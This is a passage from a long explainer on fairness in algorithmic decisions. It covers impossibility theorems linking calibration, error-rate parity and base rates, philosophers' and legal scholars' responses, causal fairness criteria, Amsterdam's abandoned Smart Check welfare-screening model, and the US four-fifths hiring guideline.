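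On COMPAS, the method removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated, whereas Pleiss and colleagues had found their own version infeasible. The results differ because Pleiss and colleagues compared average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar compared decisions. In the example above, the average score for positives is still 0.625 in group A and 0.453 in group B. The risk among flagged people is also 75% in one group and 56% in the other, so the decision fails predictive parity.

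Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also start from calibrated scores, but make the decisions equally reliable across groups instead. They tested their method on FICO credit scores. The most accurate rule classified 88.2% of people correctly, but 91% of the white borrowers it predicted would repay did so, compared with 79% of the Black borrowers. Among those it predicted would default, 20% of white and 13% of Black borrowers repaid. Their adjusted rule brings these figures to 91% and 23% in both groups and still classifies 86.8% of people correctly, but it has to make some decisions about white borrowers partly at random. Error rates still differ between the groups, although the method can also find the rule closest to equalized odds.

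### Changing the base rates

All the results so far treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people respond to the rule. In their model, each person chooses whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying tax, and a tool then tries to recognise those who complied and gives them a favourable decision. Compliance has a private cost. It also raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR). A person therefore complies if

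cost ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

where r, the stakes, is how much the favourable decision is worth. The designer first equalises error rates between the groups and then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply equally often. Once the base rates match, the tool satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity together.

In Penn and Patty's first example, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive. If the tool approves 75% of people who comply and 25% of those who don't, the designer can raise the second group's compliance to 50% by making approval worth 2 units of cost to its members and nothing to the first group. The same decision then has different consequences for the two groups. They prove that this is unavoidable when compliance costs are higher in one group across the whole distribution.

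Equal stakes can equalise compliance between the groups under other patterns of cost. In one example, a large reward for everyone raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In another, equal stakes can equalise the groups only by penalising compliance, which lowers it to 16% in both. The approach also requires behaviour that people can still change, so it cannot help with a medical diagnosis or a past criminal record.

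### Predicting more than a yes or a no

Many predictions concern amounts, such as income, and the impossibility result does not always hold for them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a counterexample. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tool's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the upper or lower half. It predicts the average for each half, 0.75 for the upper and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, so its average outcome is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the other group. Within each half, the two groups have the same distribution of outcomes.

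The predictions are calibrated, since people with a prediction of 0.75 have an average outcome of 0.75 in both groups. They are also balanced, because any two people with the same outcome are in the same half and get the same prediction. Yet the base rates, here the average outcomes, differ greatly between the groups, and the predictions are far from perfect.

The example depends on the sudden jump from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome and one group's share of the population only rises, or only falls, as outcomes increase. It also returns if the outcome is turned back into a yes or a no. Suppose a bank asks only whether the outcome exceeds 0.75. The answer is yes for 45% of one group and 5% of the other. A calibrated score based on the same information gives 0.5 to people in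 the upper half of outcomes and 0 to people in the lower half. Among people whose answer is no, the average score is therefore 0.41 in the first group and 0.03 in the second.

### Longer lists of criteria and general-purpose models

These approaches narrow the conflict, but a theorem by Matsui Smola and Smola extends it by showing that a model can pass any finite list of group comparisons and still fail another. Their short geometric proof represents each person's data as a vector, usually with infinitely many coordinates. It uses a characteristic kernel, a method that gives two groups the same average vector only if their data have the same distribution. The difference between the two average vectors is δ. Each criterion is also a vector, v, and the gap it measures between the groups is the dot product of v and δ. A model passes the criterion when that product is zero, meaning v and δ are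 perpendicular.

If the groups' data have different distributions, δ is not zero. If the model passes every criterion on the list, δ is perpendicular to all of them. Scaling δ to length 1 then gives a new criterion that is perpendicular to the others. The model fails this criterion because the gap it measures is the length of δ, which is greater than zero.

Loosening the criteria doesn't help unless the groups were already nearly alike. If a list has m mutually perpendicular criteria of length 1, each with a gap of at most ε, some other criterion still fails whenever δ, the difference between the groups, is longer than √m × ε. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal, but unlike the result of Kleinberg and colleagues, it doesn't force anyone to give up a criterion. It shows only that passing a finite list cannot prove that two groups are alike in every respect. A long enough list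 can prove this if the data can take only a limited number of values. In the experiment on COMPAS data, two criteria chosen to capture as much variation as possible left a difference too small to measure.

Language models raise a more basic difficulty, because a general-purpose model has no single population, outcome or decision from which to calculate an error rate. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that each of the usual group criteria is intractable for such models, even on its own. Different uses and populations call for different fairness requirements, and no model can meet them all. Developers cannot simply hide sensitive attributes such as race or gender, because the training data are unstructured text. Developers also combine models, and a system built from fair models is not necessarily fair.

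This argument concerns what developers can feasibly check, and it applies most strongly to a claim that a model is fair in general. If an employer uses a language model only to sort applications for one job, there is again a population and a decision, so the employer can count errors in the ordinary way. The older impossibility results apply in that case as well.

### What makes the conflict large or small

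Elzayn and Goldin also derived an equation that shows how large the conflict is for any yes-or-no outcome. It assumes that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. Take the gap between the groups' average scores among negatives, the same gap among positives, and the miscalibration between groups, and weight each by how many people it affects and how evenly the groups are mixed there. The three then add up to

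mean squared error × (group A's share of positives − group A's share of negatives)

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and the true outcome, which is 0 or 1. For the calibrated scores in the invented example, it is 0.155. Group A makes up 62.5% of positives and 41.7% of negatives, a difference of 0.208, so the total is 0.155 × 0.208, or 0.032. About nine-tenths of it comes from the gap among negatives. A designer can move this total from one kind of unfairness to another, but only better predictions or more similar groups can shrink it. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew as well.

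The total can hide unfairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For example, the tool in the last section predicted group A perfectly and gave everyone in group B a score of 0.5. Negatives in group B scored 0.5 too high and positives scored 0.5 too low, so the total is zero.

Chouldechova's formula expresses the same dependence in terms of flags. The table below assumes that group A has a base rate of 50%. It also assumes that the share of positives the tool catches equals the share of its flags that are correct, and that this share is the same in both groups. The entries are the resulting gaps between the groups' false positive rates, in percentage points.

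| Positives caught and flags right | Group B's base rate: 45% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.3 | 22.9 | 35.6 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The gap is small enough that many people might accept it if the groups have similar base rates or the tool is very accurate. When the tool is mediocre and the base rates are very different, the gap exceeds any reasonable tolerance.

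Greater accuracy does not make demographic parity easier to reconcile with equal error rates. For a yes-or-no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap between groups in the share flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, is at least the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That minimum rises as the tool gets better at telling positives from negatives.

In the COMPAS data, base rates differed substantially between the groups, and the tool's accuracy was modest, with only about 60% of its flags correct. If it had also caught 60% of positives in both groups, the formula with ProPublica's uncorrected base rates would give a gap of about 16 points in false positive rates. The actual gap was 22 points. Raising both 60% figures to 75% would reduce the calculated gap to about 10 points, which is why Pleiss and colleagues recommend collecting more data, or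 more informative data, about Black defendants.

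## Which fairness criterion should win?

Manish Raghavan, who helped prove one of the impossibility theorems, surveyed the responses to them in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024) and found no consensus on which criterion to give up. Some writers argue that fairness doesn't require most of the criteria. Others would weigh consequences instead, or change what courts and employers do with predictions.

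### Is calibration the only requirement?

If a perfectly fair procedure can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, invents a test case because real predictions about people are too disputed to serve as one. Each person gets a random coin and goes to a random room, A or B. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

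Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
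| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that were right | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm fails equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, the algorithm satisfies only calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for a prediction to be fair, so the theorems do not show that fair prediction is impossible. The philosopher Robert Long had already argued in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

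Hedden's method could narrow down the rival definitions of any moral concept. One looks for a case where everybody agrees that the concept applies, then discards the definitions that imply it doesn't. The case must be that clear and also resemble the cases people care about.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others. They accept Hedden's argument for coins but deny that it covers most machine learning, where the other fairness criteria might still be necessary. They argue that tossing a coin a thousand times shows its bias, but nobody can rerun a defendant's life, so a risk tool has to predict from other people's records.

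Hedden's paper contains a partial answer. In this version of his example, real people are randomly assigned to two rooms, and the algorithm can be any whose scores match each person's true probability of, say, defaulting on a loan. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room. This version allows the algorithm to learn from other people's data, but it still assumes that the scores match each person's true probability, which nobody can check for a real defendant. Hedden also grants that race, unlike a room, affects people's circumstances and has been a basis of oppression. His example is therefore narrow, but it usefully proves that unequal error rates alone do not make a prediction unfair.

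Hedden defends calibration's special status with the familiar argument that a score should mean the same thing for every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once. She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups, defined by race, age and sex. Among people with that score, 80% of Black people and 80% of white people turn out positive, and so do 80% of 20-year-olds and 80% of 35-year-olds. But the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. If Emily, a white woman of 20, scores 8, her risk is 80% if we classify her as white, 67.5% if we classify her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts.

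Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the tool for more groups may make it more accurate, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong. Hu concludes only that this popular argument for calibration fails, not that calibration is worthless. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

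The philosopher Benjamin Eva, whose argument Hu discusses, uses an example about drivers to argue that fairness does not require calibration. A tool assigns a risk of 5% to drivers with good credit and 10% to drivers with bad credit. The true risk is 3.75% for all young drivers, but 2.5% for old drivers with good credit and 5% for those with bad credit. Compared with how it treats young drivers, the tool is too harsh on old drivers with good credit and too lenient on those with bad credit. Eva considers it fair to both age groups because the two differences cancel out. Hu points out that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit.

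Even if calibration survives these objections, it can conflict with another natural requirement, that an algorithm should ignore group membership. Hedden supposes the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A lands heads 10% of the time and every coin in room B 30% of the time. The only way to calibrate the scores is to base them on the room. He would give up the requirement to ignore groups, so he still has to choose between requirements after eliminating most of the criteria.

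### Unequal errors as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that calibration, which makes scores equally accurate for each group, bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Instead of calibration, she proposes comparing groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate.

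The ratio of false positives to false negatives can show how much worse a decision-maker considers one mistake than the other. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black defendants would discriminate, and its error ratios might show it. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's false positive rate was about 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants and about half its false negative rate for white defendants.

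Hellman gives an example in which a professor grades 100 women and 100 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, grade A | 60 | 16 |
| Unprepared, grade A | 20 | 5 |
| Prepared, grade C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, grade C | 14 | 57 |

The grades are about equally reliable for both sexes. Among students who received an A, 75% of the women and 76% of the men were prepared. Among those who received a C, 70% of the women and 72% of the men were unprepared. But 58% of the prepared men received a C, compared with 9% of the prepared women, and only 8% of the unprepared men received an A, compared with 59% of the unprepared women.

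Hellman does not conclude that the exam is unfair to men. She concedes that the ratio depends on who is in each group and on the standard the decision-maker applies. For example, Hedden's coin algorithm applies a single rule but has a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, especially when one group has suffered discrimination.

An investigation might find that the data are wrong, for example because arrests partly reflect where the police patrol, or that the data are accurate but record an earlier injustice. Suppose many Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and that leaving early predicts reoffending. A court that counts this against them treats them worse because somebody already treated them badly. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She sees the same problem when a parole board keeps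 a prisoner locked up partly because he suffered abuse as a child.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a risk tool by its overall effect on a minority, including the people it protects from crime, since victims and offenders often belong to the same group. Hellman uses the exam example to disagree. When prepared men receive Cs, unprepared men who never took the exam face less competition for jobs. This benefits them but does not make the exam fairer to the men who took it.

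Hedden accepts that violating the criteria he rejects can be evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree less than they first seem to. If violations of a moral concept's definitions are treated as warnings, a conflict between the definitions matters less, because two measures can both be informative even if no decision can satisfy both. But the theorems make some warning almost inevitable, so someone still has to decide which warnings justify an investigation.

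### Weighing consequences instead

A court could also stop trying to equalise rates and ask which decisions do the most good. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from the costs and benefits of each decision. Let c be the cost of detaining someone and b the benefit of preventing a violent crime. Detaining a defendant with risk r is expected to yield

r × b − c

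which is positive when r is greater than c/b. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the court should detain everyone whose risk exceeds 25%, whatever their race.

Such a rule usually produces unequal error rates, even if the court knows everyone's risk exactly. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, of whom 400 have a risk of 50% and 600 a risk of 10%. It detains the 400. Of the 740 people who would not have committed a violent crime, it detained 200, so its false positive rate is 27%. The police then start making arrests for minor drug offences, which brings in another 1,000 defendants with a risk of 5%. The court releases all of them and detains the same 400 people, but the false positive rate falls to 12%, or 200 out of 1,690.

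If these two sets of defendants were different ethnic groups, the court would have unequal error rates despite applying the same standard to everyone. The group with the lower rate might also be worse off, because the police had arrested more of its members for minor offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a policing change of this kind to argue that false positive rates are a poor measure of how a group is faring. Error rates depend on people far from the cut-off, but they think fairness depends on how the court treats people close to it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

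In the data from Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. If the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above 25%, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to use a cut-off of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these two cut-offs the other way round, but the rest of their argument fits only this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. If most victims come from the offender's own community, both communities would be worse off.

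They also dispute Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalized odds rewards better data. One measure of a tool's accuracy is the chance that it gives a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender. Their model reached 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could make the false positive rates equal by discarding information about Black defendants until the accuracy measure for them fell to 57% (50% is no better than chance).

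Calibration does not satisfy them either. Imagine a neighbourhood where, among both Black and white residents, half the loan applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A bank that looks only at addresses gives them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated for both races. If it rejects everyone who scores above 15%, it turns away all the reliable borrowers in the neighbourhood. If Black applicants mostly live in such neighbourhoods, a bank could discriminate against them in this way. American banks once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal.

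The obvious difficulty is choosing values for b and c. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detention might do more damage in one community than in another, which could justify different cut-offs, and that a college might value diversity for the benefit of all its students. Much of the dispute about fairness then becomes a dispute about b and c. This still helps people who disagree about the word "fair" but agree on which outcomes are better, because they can choose a policy without defining the word. The same would hold for any other contested moral word. The approach helps less when people also disagree about the outcomes.

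The estimated risks can also be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which are thought to be less biased than arrests for minor offences. They doubt that parity criteria can generally repair bad data, but Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, whose work Raghavan describes, found that requiring equal error rates makes decisions more accurate under certain assumptions about how the data became biased. A court needs evidence from outside the biased data to know whether those assumptions hold.

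### Causal criteria

Statistical criteria compare groups without considering why they differ. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues tried to remedy this in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They call a decision about someone counterfactually fair if it would have been equally likely had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changing accordingly. For a person with features x in group a, and any other group a′, this means

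P(flagged, had the group been a | x, a) = P(flagged, had the group been a′ | x, a)

Both sides refer to the same actual person, and we compute the right-hand side from a causal model, as with the patient who died after treatment.

In an example from "Counterfactual Fairness", aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, so an insurer charges more for red cars. Members of one ethnic group also tend to choose red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never asks about ethnicity, yet it charges a careful driver from this group more than it would probably have charged him had he belonged to another group. This pricing violates counterfactual fairness, so hiding ethnicity from the insurer isn't enough to meet the criterion. But whether a price meets it depends on the causal model, and experts can disagree about which model is right.

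*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan et al., 2022) proves that policies satisfying several causal fairness criteria are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another available policy that every stakeholder would prefer. In the paper's main example, a college has a limited number of places, and its stakeholders care about both academic preparation and diversity but disagree about how much each matters.

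The proof makes two main assumptions. First, the stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants from the same group, although they may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups. Second, applicants vary smoothly, so no large block of them is tied. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but are so rare among possible populations that encountering one would be a coincidence.

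The result also covers ordinary equalized odds, and counting equations gives a rough idea of why. If a college rejects one applicant and accepts a weaker one from the same group, every stakeholder would prefer to swap them. A policy can avoid this only by using a single cut-off within each group. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose. But it has to fill its places, equalise admission rates among students who would succeed, and equalise them among students who would not. Three equations with two unknowns normally have no solution. A college that insists on equalized odds therefore has to reject some stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones from the same group, or leave places empty.

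Nilforoshan and colleagues prove an even more drastic result for one prominent causal criterion: the college must give everyone the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. Counterfactual fairness shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two groups and a finite number of possible academic records, and any applicant might have had any of these records as a member of the other group. Each applicant's chance of admission must then equal the average chance across the records she might have had in the other group. Take the applicant with the highest chance, say 60%. The average across those records is also 60%, and since none of them can have a chance above 60%, every record in the other group must have a chance of exactly 60%. The same argument in reverse gives 60% to everyone in her own group. The conclusion would be less extreme if group membership affected only some features,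 or affected them only slightly.

Someone who values a fairness criterion for its own sake need not be persuaded by the theorem. She might reject a policy that violates the criterion even if it produces a better-prepared and more diverse class, and the theorem's stakeholders do not include people like her. The theorem therefore shows what institutions give up by satisfying the criteria, but not whether they should. Still, these criteria were meant to capture fairness better than the statistical ones did, and they can lead to a lottery that few of their supporters would want. A definition of a moral concept can match intuition in the examples that inspired it and still have bad consequences when an institution applies it to everyone.

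### Changing the decision or the institution

All these proposals assume that an institution will sort people by a prediction and then reward or punish them. As Raghavan explains, the scholar Ben Green would instead first identify the relevant inequalities, then look for reforms that would reduce them, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. On this view, fairness measures matter only if they help reduce those inequalities, so a conflict between the measures does not prevent reform. Narayanan likewise argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that its harms depend on the organisation using it.

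Raghavan's survey includes several concrete proposals. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson wants courts to respond to high risk with support instead of jail. Bernard Harcourt, another legal scholar, argues that punishment should depend only on what people have done, which removes the need for a prediction. The sociologist Jenny Davis and her co-authors want hiring algorithms to give higher scores to women and other underrepresented applicants, to make up for past exclusion.

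The theorems apply equally to predictions of who needs support, so Mayson's proposal is still subject to them. But the errors do less damage, because a false positive leads to an unnecessary offer of help rather than an unnecessary night in jail. If help is scarce, the more serious error becomes the false negative, in which a person who needed support did not get it, and a court would have to monitor the false negative rate instead.

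A judge with a defendant in front of her cannot redesign the bail system, and a company that sells risk scores has little reason to try. Green accepts that deciding which social hierarchies to reform, and how, is politically contested. Hedden defends calibration but agrees with part of the institutional argument. He compares algorithms to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. It may be best to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for people on low incomes. If a tax cut is politically impossible, exempting poorer drivers may be second best. Similarly, a designer might have good reason to adjust a fair algorithm when nobody will fix the injustice around it.

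When every available option violates some reasonable definition of fairness, or of any other moral concept, the problem may be the options. But recognizing this helps only people who have the power to create new ones.

### Does the number measure fairness?

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach treat the choice of fairness criterion as a measurement problem. Social scientists often study things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or poverty, and have to infer them from things they can. Fairness and the risk of reoffending also cannot be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach want designers to separate the concept from the number used to measure it, and to test whether the number captures the concept.

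In a hypothetical case, two groups each contain 1,000 people, and 300 in each group reoffend. The police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, so the recorded base rates are 24% and 15%. If a designer uses arrests as the outcome, the impossibility results will apply even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Part of the conflict between criteria then comes from the arrest records, and choosing a different criterion will not correct them.

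Fairness itself is harder to measure because people disagree about what it is. Hu observes that philosophers in this debate often mean different things by "fairness". Eva writes about fairness to groups, Hedden about fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, and Long about fair procedures, yet they respond to one another as if they were discussing the same thing. Two definitions that seem to compete may therefore measure different things that are both called fairness.

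Jacobs and Wallach borrow their tests from the social sciences. These include whether a measure covers every important part of the concept, whether it agrees with other accepted measures, and what happens once people start using it. Demographic parity does badly on the first test if fairness includes choosing carefully, because the employer who picks women at random can still satisfy it. Experiments like those Raghavan describes, in which members of the public judge which decisions seem fair, can provide further evidence about what people mean by "fairness".

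These tests cannot pick a single winner while people disagree about what fairness is, because each side will check a measure against its own idea of fairness. They can rule out measures that fit nobody's idea, and they make each side say what it is trying to measure. A court may still care about what both sides are measuring, as it might in the dispute over COMPAS, and must then decide which matters more for bail.

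## What happened when institutions had to choose a fairness criterion?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. The city picked one fairness criterion, adjusted the model to meet it and tested it on real applicants. It then abandoned the model, partly because the model had failed by the city's own criterion. The choice is unusually well documented because the city shared its code and test results with journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the data, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the people involved.

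### Amsterdam's choice

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first reading, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors more often. Its designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as her total assets and whether she had received benefits before, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age.

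The first version still produced different results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the table below, "wrongly flagged" applications are those that were flagged but did not need investigating. The first four rows are Lighthouse Reports' figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
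| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. Northpointe and ProPublica had disagreed over the same two measures in the COMPAS dispute.

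The city chose the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share (and sometimes, confusingly, the false positive rate). Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the measure in the third row because they thought it concerned the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups.

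This criterion has a consequence that is easy to miss. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did nothing wrong:

false positive share = FPR × (1 − base rate)

If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 15%, with base rates as in the table, the false positive rate would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. The burden on each group would have been equal, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged than an honest Dutch one, because honest applicants make up a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group.

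The city's criterion has the advantage of being easier to combine with others. The invented tool that meets both demographic parity and predictive parity also meets Amsterdam's criterion, since it wrongly flags 75 of the 1,000 people in each group.

### Who had a say

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

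The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare, heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. After two more meetings they stopped taking part, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

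These objections were not about which error rate to choose. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that the group wanted to know whether the system would help or hurt her. Advocates thought the city should deal with rising living costs and its distrust of people on benefits. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He was probably right, because equalising wrongful investigations has little appeal to people who oppose using such a model to choose whom to investigate.

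Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the fairness work itself. He argued that even if the city removed the bias against migrants as a group, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postal codes. He also suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

### How the city adjusted the model

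In the first tests, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city tried to correct the nationality bias but not the sex bias.

The city used a technique called reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 40 Western and 60 non-Western applicants deserved investigation. The usual formula gives each of the 40 Western applicants a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 non-Western applicants a weight of 0.83. Among the rest, each of the 60 Western applicants gets 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western applicants gets 1.25. After weighting, the share who deserved investigation is 50% in both groups, so facts that merely reveal an applicant's background are less useful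 for the model's predictions. Lighthouse Reports says the city raised and lowered the weights for these four sets of applicants in the same directions.

This kind of formula does not directly target equal false positive shares, so the city had to check afterwards whether they were equal, and on the test data they largely were. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, a bias the city had not checked for, and that gap widened too.

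The theorems do not prove that narrowing one gap must widen another, and a more accurate model can narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the summer of 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The biases came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

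Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the model was likely to overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off does not explain why the biases reversed.

Chance may explain part of the gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would fall to about one in thirty. A pilot of this size could therefore give serious reason to suspect bias without being able to confirm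 it or rule it out. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and his team wanted about another year to test and refine it.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

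Applicants then went back to human caseworkers. The city had tested the caseworkers' decisions during development, which few institutions do, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the old process was biased as well. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

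Stopping was still reasonable. If a model flags more people than caseworkers do and is right about equally often, it causes more needless investigations overall, even if it spreads them evenly across groups. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because the two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced them, leaving the city only older figures for comparison.

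### The four-fifths guideline

In American hiring, regulators chose the measure and applied it to everyone. In 1978, federal agencies including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted guidelines that compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each race, sex and ethnic group. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% threshold.

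The four-fifths rule is a loosened form of demographic parity, but a low ratio of selection rates does not by itself rule out a hiring test. The employer can keep using the test if it can validate it, for example by showing that scores predict performance on the job. If another test is about equally valid and has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. Regulators can also act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one based on only a few applicants. They normally look only at the overall result of the hiring process, so an interview that favours men can escape notice if another stage favours women.

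The measure leaves out how well applicants would have done the job. A ratio of selection rates can also mislead. If an employer accepts 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82 and passes, even though women are ten times as likely to be rejected. If another employer accepts 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75 and fails, even though the selection rates differ by only 5 people in 1,000.

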